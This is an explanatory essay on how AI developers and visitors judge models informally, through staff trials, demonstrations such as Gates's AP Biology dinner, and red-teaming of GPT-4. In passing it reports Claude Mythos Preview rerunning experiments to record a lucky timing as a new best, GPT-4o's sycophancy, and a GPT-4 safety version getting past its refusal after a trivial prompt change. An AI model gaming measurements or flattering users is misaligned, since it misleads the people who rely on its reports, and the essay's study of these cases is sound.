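OpenAI was already following up on the discovery. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on code. They trace the project to an early investigation that found GPT-3 could generate simple programs from *docstrings*, the short descriptions at the top of Python functions. They call the ability rudimentary, but exciting because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. They collected the data for Codex in May 2020, two months before Shameem's tweet.

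### Simple programs and a score of zero

The same paper introduces HumanEval, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later used in its forecasts for GPT-4, and reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on it. Both findings can be correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

HumanEval contains 164 problems. In each, the model gets the opening line of a function and its docstring and has to write the rest. The resulting program must pass every automated check for that problem, of which there are 7.7 on average. The largest Codex model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a function that adds one to every number in a list, 17% at one that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% at one that involves decoding a scrambled string.

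In an informal trial, the tester chooses the task, often something simpler than an exam question, and may be impressed by a program that is nearly right. Small increases in difficulty also matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut the largest Codex model's success rate by a factor of two to three. If a model succeeds on half of one-step programs and its success rate falls by a factor of 2.5 with each further step, it will succeed on about 1% of five-step programs. An employee who tries one-step programs will report that the model can program, even though it would score close to zero on a benchmark of five-step programs.

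The number of attempts can also create a gap between a trial and a score. Chen and colleagues measure the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works, which they call pass@k. They generate *n* attempts at a problem, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k contains only failures. The score for the benchmark is the average over all problems. Suppose that 2 of 200 attempts at a problem succeed. Then pass@1 is 1%, but pass@100 is about 75%. An employee who keeps trying until something works, and a benchmark that allows one attempt, will give very different accounts of the same model.

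| Model | Code in training | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models of GPT-Neo's sizes | A very small share of web text | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 8% of the data | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 8% of the data | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | Further training on 159 GB of Python | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | Further training on 159 GB of Python | 28.8% | 72.3% |

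Repeated attempts greatly improved the scores of Codex and of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two models from outside OpenAI. The ordinary GPT models in the comparison stayed near zero even with 100 tries, so easier tasks explain the early successes better than repeated attempts do. Size may also have played a part. The zero in the paper's graph is for a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, whereas the full GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the paper does not specify which version the staff had been using when they saw the simple programs.

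A customer who wanted a programming assistant in 2020 would have been right to take the zero seriously, but the simple programs were more informative for a researcher deciding what to build next. Amodei reasoned that if so little Python in the data produced any ability, much more would produce far better results. The table supports his reasoning. GPT-J was half the size of the 12-billion-parameter GPT model and solved more than a tenth of the problems with a single attempt, apparently because its training data contained far more code.

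### Whom to invite and what to write down

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how internal experts at OpenAI spend a lot of time talking to the model before each launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These experts are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and they rely partly on judgment and taste. They are well placed to notice when a model departs from its intended behaviour, but staff trying the model in an open Slack channel are more likely to test something unrelated to that behaviour.

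Mayne's experience shows what someone from another field can contribute. He was not an AI researcher when OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-3, he explains in *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*. Many others received the same invitation, but he tested the model constantly and reported to the team preparing it for customers, including on which abilities were reliable and which seemed to be illusions. The team needed this information because business clients were asking what they could do with the model. OpenAI then hired him.

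Testers must next decide what to record. To repeat a trial, someone needs the exact prompt, the model version and its settings. To interpret it, they also need the number of attempts, including the failed ones, and ideally what the tester expected beforehand. The settings are easy to neglect but can change the result. For example, *temperature* controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. A mid-sized Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given one attempt and 0.8 when given 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

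Mayne built many tests of how long a prompt could get before GPT-3 lost track of the content. He never turned them into a formal collection, but he published some of the results. On his website, he reports that GPT-3 could recall details from a 1,500-word article and repeat more than 250 items from a list. These figures are more useful to a developer choosing the length of documents to offer customers than a general impression that the model has a good memory.

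A proper test is worth writing when the developer wants to compare models or when a decision depends on the answer. This can be a lot of work. OpenAI's team wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems.

Anthropic similarly measured an oddity in its models' behaviour. Researchers had noticed that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they tended to drift into what the researchers called a "spiritual bliss" state, full of cosmic themes and celebratory symbols. For its 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations for each of several models, each with 30 turns and a variation on the same opening instruction. The pattern appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those between models from the 4.5 generation onwards, a change that an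 anecdote about one model could not have shown.

### How staff trials mislead

People remember successes better than failures, and hackathons add to this bias because participants present what worked. Mayne reports getting a hundred applications from GPT-4 but does not say how many attempts failed. His programs show that the model could produce a variety of small applications, but not how reliably. The problem gets worse when many employees take part. If 50 people each try ten unusual requests and the model succeeds at 2% of them, the channel will contain about ten successes, and colleagues will pass on those rather than the failures.

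Anthropic's card describes Mythos Preview making this error. A user had asked the model to make a program run faster. At the end of the task, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement. Its notes gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. Because the notes included the typical time, a reader could see what had happened, whereas a Slack post with a screenshot of the best result usually omits that figure.

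Testers also tend to share interests and concerns. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI relies on hands-on trials to notice behaviours like this as well as capabilities. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the testers explicitly flagged it, partly because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do the most harm.

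Some of the testers had nevertheless reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But it had scored well on formal tests and a small group of users had reacted positively, so OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The informal trial had been the better guide, although nobody could have said beforehand what was wrong. OpenAI concluded that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed. It has since been adding a test for sycophancy, and promised to give hands-on trials more weight.

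Experts can also dwell too much on a model's errors. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, staff gave it five English sentences with French translations, followed by a sixth sentence in English, which the model translated. Amodei recalls that the translation was terrible, hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people focused on the poor quality, but he and his colleagues noticed that a model trained only to predict text had inferred the task from the prompt. Their observation was the better guide to what larger models would do.

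Mayne read every sample that OpenAI published from GPT-2, including an article of several hundred words about unicorns in the Andes. It began coherently, but later gave the unicorns the wrong number of horns. He took the coherent opening as evidence that the approach could become important if OpenAI scaled it up, and he used the error to work out where the next model might fail. He thinks small models are good to learn from because their limitations are obvious, while the same limitations may remain in larger models and be harder to see.

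Developers can also overrate a new model and so underestimate how much the next one will improve. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei says that when he first looked at GPT-3, it seemed to have grasped the essence of language. He therefore wondered whether further scaling was the best path or whether adding other kinds of training would be more efficient. He says he was surprised by how much further there was to go.

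### Staff trials of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports that early signs during training suggested Mythos Preview would be very strong, and that it worried the model might damage internal systems. So, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The first early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

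Employees got different results depending on how they used the model. Those who worked with it interactively, giving an instruction and waiting for the reply, were often unsure of the benefit, and some thought it too slow. It did better when employees described a programming task, explained how to check progress and left it alone for hours. One tester found that it had got a set of programming tools running on a system that did not support them, by downloading a program meant for another system and modifying it. If all the engineers had kept working as they did with earlier models, the company would have underestimated this one.

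The card includes a section of staff observations called "Impressions", which Anthropic offers as illustration, not as evidence for or against its formal tests. For part of it, the company gave the model access to internal Slack discussions about the model and asked it to describe its own behaviour. Different copies gave consistent answers, but Anthropic warns that the model tends to produce accounts that are too tidy. The consistency is also weak evidence that the answers are accurate, since the copies share the same weights and read the same discussions.

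Staff experience was, however, Anthropic's main evidence on whether Mythos Preview could replace its research scientists and engineers. The company's automated research tasks had helped to rule this out for earlier models, which failed them. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human threshold on every task, so the tasks could no longer show that it fell short. The company concluded, mainly from extensive daily use, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

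Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so. Two people changing their answers would shift the result by 11 percentage points. A follow-up with only the people who answered yes could only lower the figure, so it would also have to include those who answered no.

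To support its judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two consecutive messages from a user. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations. It tested the interface only after the user asked it to, and found that consecutive messages are accepted. Anthropic chose the examples from internal reports because they illustrated recurring problems and were easy to share, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the model makes such mistakes. The overall conclusion was the judgment of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had spoken to employees and watched them work. Anthropic considers that judgment well informed but concedes that its basis is hard to show to others.

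## Demonstrations and dinners with visitors

Staff impressions are hard to convey to people who have not used the model, so developers who want outsiders to see what it can do give them informal demonstrations. Investors, potential customers, politicians and reporters have attended these, sometimes months before the public could use the model. They see genuine output, but the developer usually chooses the questions and the day.

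In 2022 OpenAI showed an early version of GPT-4 at a dinner in Bill Gates's house. The demonstration was better evidence than most because Gates doubted the technology and had chosen the test himself.

### Gates's challenge

Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, and he had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalls visits at which they showed him GPT-2, a robotic arm and a program that played the video game Dota. He did not expect language models, even GPT-3, to learn as people do, who can read a biology book and use the knowledge both to pass a test and to create new medicines. Gates had assumed that a machine would need to store such knowledge explicitly. He still finds it strange that statistical training works when nobody can point to where the model keeps a particular fact.

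In *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023), a podcast episode with the educator Sal Khan, Gates says that the model OpenAI kept showing him seemed "kind of an idiot savant" and not practical. He told the company he would ignore the model until it scored a 5, the highest mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take at the end of a college-level course. He thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria.

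In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates explains that he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He also required the model to answer questions it had not been specifically trained to answer. Without this condition, OpenAI could have met the challenge by training the model on old exam papers.

### The dinner

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another of its leaders, took the model to Gates's house on Lake Washington, outside Seattle. About thirty people came, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. OpenAI's team set up a huge screen outside the living room. Brockman put the questions to the model, and Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal at an international biology olympiad as a schoolgirl, graded the answers. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New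 York Times article that ABS News Service reprinted, gives the most detailed account of the evening.

The first question was about polar molecules. The model chose the right option and explained its choice. Brockman said that OpenAI had trained it only to give an answer, and that its conversational manner "kind of fell out, almost magically". The model answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

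The model also answered six open-ended questions, and Gates calls its answers outstanding. It earned a 5 on the exam as a whole, which he equates with an A or A+ in a college course. The group then asked it a nonscientific question, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. Only one earlier demonstration had struck him as equally revolutionary. In 1980, the programmer Charles Simonyi showed him a graphical user interface, the forerunner of the windows and icons on modern computers.

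Two years after the essay, Gates said in his conversation with Microsoft Research that the model had gotten one question totally wrong, presumably the one it missed out of 60. It had done so well by then that the guests kept thinking the mistake must be theirs. They later understood that the early models were remarkably weak at mathematics.

The accounts differ on when all this happened.

| Account | Challenge | Dinner | Time between them |
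|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, March 2023 | Mid-2022 | September 2022 | "A few months" |
| *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, August 2023 | June | Early September | Two to three months, from the dates |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Late March, from the interval | 24 August 2022 | Five months |
| Microsoft Research, 2025 | No date | No date | About six months |

The date of the challenge matters more than a difference of a week or two in the date of the dinner, because it determines how long OpenAI had to prepare for this particular exam. Gates met with the company's leaders repeatedly and may have raised the idea more than once, so the accounts could refer to different conversations.

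The accounts also conflict on who marked the exam. Gates credits an outside expert, while Metz and colleagues name Voss, an OpenAI employee. Both could be right if Voss marked the multiple-choice section at the dinner and somebody else scored the open answers, but that is a guess. GeekWire called the expert "independent" on the day Gates's essay appeared, but it was paraphrasing him and had no separate evidence.

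It hardly matters who marked the multiple-choice section, because the marker only compares letters with an answer key. Marking an open answer means deciding how much credit an incomplete explanation deserves, and an employee of the company whose model is being tested is a poor choice to decide that, even if she knows biology well.

### What 59 right answers establish

Guessing among four options would give about 15 right answers out of 60, so luck cannot explain 59. The model's true success rate could still differ somewhat from the 98.3% that the guests saw. A confidence interval gives the plausible range, and one formula that works well for scores close to 100% is the Wilson interval:

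[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 59/60 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 91% to 99.7%. A model with a true rate of 91% would get 59 or more right on about one in 40 such exams.

The calculation treats the 60 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, so its result applies only to AP Biology multiple-choice questions. The same model might do far worse in another subject, or on biology questions without answer options, and even a careful calculation would not show this.

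Gates had originally wondered whether a model could absorb knowledge well enough both to pass an exam and to help create new medicines, but the dinner addressed only the exam. He came away believing that an age of cheap intelligence had begun. The 60 exam questions were not enough to justify his enthusiasm, although later models have justified much of it.

The evening surprised Gates, who later told Altman in a podcast interview that he had been "very skeptical", according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT*. It is less clear that the score surprised OpenAI. The company had worked towards this exam and proposed the meeting, so its staff presumably expected a good result. The model's explanations are more likely to have been a surprise. If Brockman's remark was accurate, OpenAI had trained the model to give answers, and it could also discuss them.

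### Had the model seen the questions?

Contamination is the most serious objection to the result, and the main reason to worry about it comes from Khan. He runs Khan Academy, a non-profit educational website with a large library of AP Biology questions. In *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he says OpenAI approached him when it was about two weeks from finishing the first training of its new model. OpenAI wanted the model to be really good at AP Biology and asked whether it could use his questions "to either evaluate or train". In return, Khan Academy might get access to the model.

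If OpenAI kept the questions out of the training data, they would have served as a fair practice exam. Training on them would have violated Gates's condition, even if none of them came up at the dinner. Khan does not say what OpenAI did with them. Gates does not identify the exam paper Brockman used or say whether copies were already on the web.

It is possible to work out how much contamination the result would require. Suppose the model had memorised the answers to m of the 60 questions and could answer a share r of the others. Its expected score would be

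m + r(60 − m)

A model that could answer only half of the unfamiliar questions would need to have memorised 58 questions for an expected score of 59, and one that could answer 80% of them would still need to have memorised 55. A few leaked questions therefore cannot explain the result. The training data would have to contain all or nearly all of the exam, and the model would have to have memorised it. That is conceivable for a published exam, because a web page with one of its questions probably has the rest, along with the answers.

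Preparation also weakens the result even when no exam questions have leaked. Gates meant biology to stand for learning in general. If OpenAI put extra work into biology because he had named it, the score is weaker evidence of how the model would do in history or chemistry. Gates could have avoided this by asking for a model that could pass any AP exam and picking the subject at random at dinner.

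The presenter also chooses when to give the demonstration, which raises a different problem. Gates remembers Altman and Brockman contacting him in late August to say that they wanted to show him the model. They were very unlikely to do so while it was still failing practice exams, so the guests were almost certain to see a success. The model's answers were still real, but the guests had no way to learn which other exams it would have failed, or how many earlier versions had failed this one.

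Gates was not an entirely detached examiner either. He no longer took part in Microsoft's daily business, but he kept in regular touch with its executives, and the company had put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Nearly everyone present had reason to want a good result. His doubts still make the demonstration more convincing, because he set the pass mark before he saw the result and chose one he expected to take years to reach.

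### An exam written for people

An exam can be free of contamination and still be the wrong test for a model. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft in 2022 who later moved to OpenAI, told Microsoft Research that the United States Medical Licensing Examination is a great test of people's medical knowledge but not a great one for an AI system, because its questions aren't the right ones.

Any exam tests a small part of what a biologist or doctor needs to know, and its designers assume that someone who does well on that part also knows the rest. A student who gets 59 of 60 biology questions right can almost certainly do simple arithmetic and follow the rules of a puzzle. Examiners do not test for this because in people these abilities tend to go together.

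Language models often had one ability but lacked others that usually accompany it in people. Gates told Khan that the model could not solve a Sudoku, and that when someone pointed out the bad solution, it replied that it must have mistyped. Khan found similar gaps when OpenAI showed him GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. In Masters of Scale's *Meet your kid's new AI tutor*, he recalls that it had trouble with mathematics and made up facts, yet could act like a strong tutor in some substantial ways. Anyone who judged the model by human standards would have overestimated it based on its biology or underestimated it based on its arithmetic.

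High test scores may not lead to useful work either. Bubeck describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors alone were right in about 75% of cases, ChatGPT alone in 90%, and doctors using ChatGPT in only 80%. He blames the interface, since busy doctors do not want to sit and type prompts. Demonstrations rarely show this problem because the person typing already knows how to use the model.

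### Questions that OpenAI could not prepare for

The question about the sick child had one advantage over the exam, because OpenAI had no warning of it and it is unlikely that anyone had trained the model for its exact wording. But the guests had not agreed beforehand on what a good answer would contain, and they judged the reply after an hour or more of impressive biology answers. To test Gates's claim that the model did better than most people in the room, several guests could have written their own answers first and had someone read all the replies aloud without saying which was the model's.

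Bubeck supplied a tougher question soon afterwards. OpenAI's DALL·E had already persuaded him that a model could combine concepts, because it could draw an avocado-shaped armchair. He still thought that language models could not reason, and he spent about a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type never would. He took this work to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, along with a question that he believed no language model could answer. Gates suggested trying it on a new model that OpenAI had recently shown him, GPT-4, which solved it on the spot.

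This test was small but well designed. Bubeck committed to a prediction before anyone typed the question, as Alec Radford did when he named tasks he was sure GPT-1 would fail. OpenAI had no part in choosing the example. Bubeck also claimed that success was impossible, and a single success can refute that claim if it was not a lucky guess. One success could not show how often the model would solve such problems, however. Bubeck does not describe the question in the podcast, so nobody else can repeat the test from his account.

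Khan tested the model differently, by asking follow-up questions about one exam question. OpenAI's staff showed him an AP Biology question and asked him for the answer. He thought it was C, and the model also chose C. He then had the staff ask the model why C was right and why the other options were wrong, and he asked for ten more questions of the same kind. He thought the new questions were all pretty good.

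A model that had memorised the answer key could give the letter C, but the key would help it less with explaining the answer and not at all with writing new questions. Follow-up requests like Khan's take a few minutes and give a visitor a fair idea of whether a correct answer reflects more than memorisation. They work best when the visitor knows the subject, since a wrong explanation can sound as fluent as a right one.

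### Mayne's set list

Most demonstrations have a different purpose from Gates's dinner. Andrew Mayne, for example, had to explain GPT-3 to reporters, politicians, developers and board members. *GPT Demo Set List* lists the prompts he used and explains the purpose of each. Mayne had once been a magician who performed his tricks in a set order to get a particular response, and he later realised that he had built the same sort of act around a language model.

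He opened with the beginning of the Gettysburg Address written as a string of numbers, one for each token, to show the audience that the model receives numbers where a person would see words. This helped explain why the model sometimes made odd mistakes on tasks that seemed easy. He then gave the model the words "A long time ago". At a low temperature, which leaves little to chance, it tended to continue with something like *Star Wars*. At a higher temperature, the continuations varied wildly.

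Later prompts were closer to things that the visitors might want to do:

- The model rewrote an encyclopedia passage about Jupiter for a seven- or eight-year-old, which was one of Mayne's favourites for impressing people with no technical background.
- It filled in a table of films, directors and release years after he had typed only the column headings.
- It read a customer's complaint about a video game called *World War Mice* and answered questions about it, such as which product the complaint concerned and whether the customer was polite. Businesses could use this to turn messy text into orderly data.
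- It answered factual questions in the voice of Marv, a sarcastic chatbot, to show that a model could be funny and correct at once.

Mayne knew roughly what would happen in each demonstration. The list consisted of abilities that he or others at OpenAI had already found, so a demonstration was very unlikely to reveal a new one. Its purpose was to correct the audience's misconceptions. Many people at the time thought GPT-3 was a database they could question in plain English, so he asked it to write an essay comparing the television series *Stranger Things* with Stephen King's novel *It*.

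That essay is weaker evidence of originality than it looked. Reviewers had often compared the two works, and some of their articles may have been in the training data. Mayne could have made the same point more convincingly by asking his visitors to name any two works they liked. That would have made the result less predictable, which is worse for a performance but better for finding out what the model can do.

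An audience can also miss factual errors in a scripted demonstration because it is watching for something else. One of Mayne's prompts set up "Musicbot", which had to decide whether a question was about music before answering it. This extra step made it harder for users to lure the bot off topic. One sample answer in the prompt was that the Monkees wrote "I'm a Believer", but they only recorded the song, which Neil Diamond wrote. The mistake does not affect what Mayne was demonstrating, and an audience watching whether the bot stayed on topic could easily miss it.

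A fixed list of prompts does make it possible to compare models. Mayne notes that GPT-OSS 20B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, can now do everything on the list. The list therefore no longer distinguishes good models from excellent ones.

Demonstrations are dangerous when decision-makers see nothing else. Board members were among Mayne's audiences, and when GPT-4 was in testing, one member of OpenAI's board had seen only a demonstration of it. A director who watches a series of reliable successes gets a good idea of what the product is for, but almost no idea of how often it fails or what someone with bad intentions could do with it.

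### GPT-5 on film and over dinner

By 2025 OpenAI was giving demonstrations for much larger audiences. Before releasing GPT-5 that August, it held a preview for five developers and filmed them trying the model. Working programmers are good judges of code, and they can bring problems from their own projects that the company has not rehearsed, much as Bubeck brought his supposedly impossible question.

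A film is harder to interpret than a live session. The company chooses whom to invite and which minutes to show, so it can cut every failure, much as colleagues on Slack mainly share successes. Viewers also cannot tell whether a success came on the first attempt or the fifth. The complete recordings, or even just a count of the tasks and failures, would be far more informative.

OpenAI also invited reporters to an on-the-record dinner in San Francisco with Altman and other executives in the week after GPT-5's release. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes a conversation about the backlash against GPT-5, the possibility of an AI bubble and whether Altman would build a social network. Platformer's writer rated GPT-5 as clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at programming and creative writing. The model was already available in ChatGPT, so guests and readers could check this assessment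 themselves.

Gates's guests could not spend time using GPT-4 themselves in 2022, when it was still secret and the demonstration was nearly all they had to go on. After a model's release, a reporter can still use a press dinner to ask executives why they made certain choices or what they had expected. Their answers are evidence about the company, but an afternoon of using the model is a better source on its abilities.

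### How to learn more from a demonstration

Visitors learn most when they set the task themselves and decide beforehand what would count as success. Lee told Microsoft Research that a test of this kind is the first thing he tries on any new language model. He describes an imaginary patient, gives the results of a physical examination and sometimes of laboratory tests, and proposes possible diagnoses in order of priority. He always makes two deliberate mistakes, a textbook technical error and an omission.

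Lee then checks whether the model understands the case, finds the errors, and will tell him that he is wrong. By 2025 all the good models understood the case, but telling him he was wrong still seemed very hard for them. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew, praised him for the creativity of his diagnosis. A visitor without Lee's preparation might have been impressed, but he knew which two mistakes the model should have mentioned, so its fluency could not mislead him.

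The test is easy to adapt to other fields. An accountant can bring a set of books with a missing invoice, and a programmer can bring code with a bug that took a week to find. It is best to invent the material or take it from private files, and to change it for each model, because a test mentioned in a podcast or an article may end up in training data.

Someone should also write down every question and answer as they come, including the failures. Gates's guests nearly explained away the one answer that was totally wrong, though it may have been the evening's most useful result for anyone planning a product, because it pointed to the weakness in mathematics that Khan Academy soon had to work around in its AI tutor. With a written record, people would be less likely to forget one miss among 59 successes, and they could check afterwards whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

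Even a careful demonstration is usually too short to show how reliable a model is. A model that succeeds at a type of task 80% of the time will usually pass a one-question demonstration, but it will get through 20 such questions without a mistake only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). For a customer who plans to run the task thousands of times, the difference between 80% and 99% may decide whether the model is worth buying.

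Access to the model after the demonstration is the most useful thing a visitor can ask for. Khan and his chief learning officer got it over Slack the following weekend, and Khan was so absorbed that he could not sleep. About 40 of his staff then signed non-disclosure agreements and began trying the model on anything they could think of.

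## Months of testing by outsiders

Khan's staff could return to GPT-4 day after day, while Gates's dinner guests had one evening. More time makes rare behaviour visible. If a model does something in a share q of its answers, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice in one answer out of 1,000. Someone who asks 67 questions, roughly the number Gates's guests heard, has a 6% chance of seeing such an answer. After 3,000 questions, the chance is 95%.

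As with Gates's exam, the result holds only for questions of the same kind. A developer learns very little about chemistry from 3,000 questions about tax law, so it has to consider which testers to invite as well as how long to let them test.

Long access also lets testers learn how to phrase their requests, follow up strange answers, try the model on their real work and compare versions as the developer changes it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it gave customers, Microsoft researchers and a group of specialists access to the model.

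### A customer's two months

Nathan Labenz founded Waymark, a company whose software makes video advertisements from text. OpenAI valued Waymark's feedback and gave it early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, with an email encouraging customers to look beyond their existing uses. Labenz describes what followed in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and, at greater length, in a podcast excerpt that 80,000 Hours republished. Both versions date from late 2023, about a year after the events. He keeps the other people anonymous and admits that his memory of one important conversation may have changed through repeated recall.

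Within hours, Labenz was using the model instead of a search engine, and within days he was asking it medical and legal questions. An OpenAI employee then interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model could be useful in knowledge work. He replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. The employee agreed that it was stronger than earlier models, but said OpenAI had been excited about models before and customers had not always seen the potential. Labenz concluded that the people he talked to were "unclear on what they had".

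He offers two explanations. OpenAI's staff worked at the edge of human knowledge, where the model often made up answers, so they may have noticed mainly its failures. He later came to think that most of them did not yet use AI intensively, because earlier models had been too weak to help with their work.

His impression can't apply to the whole company, since Altman and Brockman were showing the model to Gates at around the same time. And the employee was cautious about whether customers would adopt the model, not about what it could do. Still, a customer who had used it for a few days apparently understood its everyday value better than the person interviewing him.

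Labenz asked whether he could help with a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team. He put his other work aside and tested GPT-4 for two months, by his count 80 hours a week. He judged that it matched experts on many routine tasks but produced no original discoveries. For example, it could write code that instructed a remote laboratory to synthesise a chemical, but not discover a new cancer drug.

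OpenAI had told the red team not to run benchmarks, a rule that Labenz found odd. He got around it by typing in individual benchmark questions, which let him roughly compare the model with published results for others. Without such a comparison, a tester can report that a model seems impressive but not how much better it is than the last one.

The first version Labenz received had learned to do whatever a user asked, including helping with violent or criminal plans. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse such requests. It refused a blunt request for help with mass killing, which might have reassured someone who tested it only once, but it complied after a trivial change to the prompt. When Labenz reported this, OpenAI's staff could not reproduce it at first, so he sent screenshots.

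### The red team and the board member

Labenz thought the red team was a poor effort. He counted about 30 participants, but only half were active, and most had little skill in prompting. OpenAI gave him little guidance, and for a time he wrote about half of the posts in the group's Slack channel. One participant reported that the model was no better than GPT-3. Labenz was sure this was wrong, and answered such reports with prompts that got much better results.

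OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a larger effort, with more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Both counts may be right. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and released the model the following March, but Labenz left around the end of October. He also judged his colleagues by how well they prompted the model, while OpenAI describes them by subject, and a leading expert on biological weapons may never have used a language model before. Neither count includes the hours the experts worked, which would be a better measure of the effort.

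Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 but was more worried about OpenAI's next model. He asked the staff running the programme whether the company had set conditions for release, and what it would do if it could not control a stronger model. They were friendly but would not discuss it. He told them he felt obliged to raise the matter with somebody more senior. He then consulted a few friends who worked on AI safety, and they advised him to approach OpenAI's board.

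The board member Labenz reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but she had not used it. As he recalls, she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. He had been testing the model for two months and was shocked that someone responsible for overseeing the company had less experience with it than one of its customers. He urged her to try it and to look into whether OpenAI's controls were keeping up with its models' abilities.

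Meanwhile, another member of the red team had told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations. The staff called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the programme for talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

OpenAI had some reason to object, because Labenz had described an unannounced model to several outsiders before he spoke to the board. But the programme had given him no approved way to take a concern beyond the people running it. OpenAI could easily have named a contact on the board or in another part of the company, which would have kept the conversation inside OpenAI.

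Labenz came to think better of OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, whose safeguards, though imperfect, worked far better than those he had tested. He accepted that he had seen GPT-4 very early in a longer process, and staff later told him that they had learned from this first attempt and would do some things differently. His remaining complaint was about a prompt for tricking people out of personal information, which he had reported during the red teaming. It worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and that model refused only the most blatant wording.

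### Nine eggs and a unicorn

Labenz did not know that Microsoft's researchers were studying GPT-4 at the same time. He thinks he would have worked much less hard if he had known. They published their results in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages by Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues. Bubeck was the mathematician whose supposedly impossible question GPT-4 had answered in front of Gates. The team used an early, text-only version of the model while OpenAI was still developing it.

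In one test, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three to spread the weight. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap. The model is very unlikely to have read a solution for these particular objects. The answer also depends on several facts at once, including that eggs roll and that a laptop is flat.

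Another test was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures with typed commands and coordinates. This is a stricter test than Mayne's flowcharts, because the horn ends up on the head only if the model works out where the head is. GPT-4's unicorn was crude but recognisable. The researchers then altered the code, removed the part that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to add it back. GPT-4 put the horn in the right place, which it could hardly have done by reciting a memorised drawing.

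By testing the model repeatedly, they saw changes that a single test would have missed. They repeated the original request three times over about a month as OpenAI refined the model, and the unicorns became more detailed. In a lecture at MIT that March, Bubeck added that the drawings later got worse when OpenAI trained the model further for safety.

Three drawings are weak evidence of a trend, though. If all three versions had been equally good, their drawings would still have appeared in order of improving quality one time in six by chance. Having people rank twenty drawings from each version, without knowing which version had made them, would have taken an afternoon and been a much stronger test.

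The researchers gave two reasons for inventing tasks instead of relying on benchmarks. They had no access to the full details of GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume that the data included every existing benchmark, or something similar. They also wanted to study work that has no single right answer, such as helping a person brainstorm. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal, and that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

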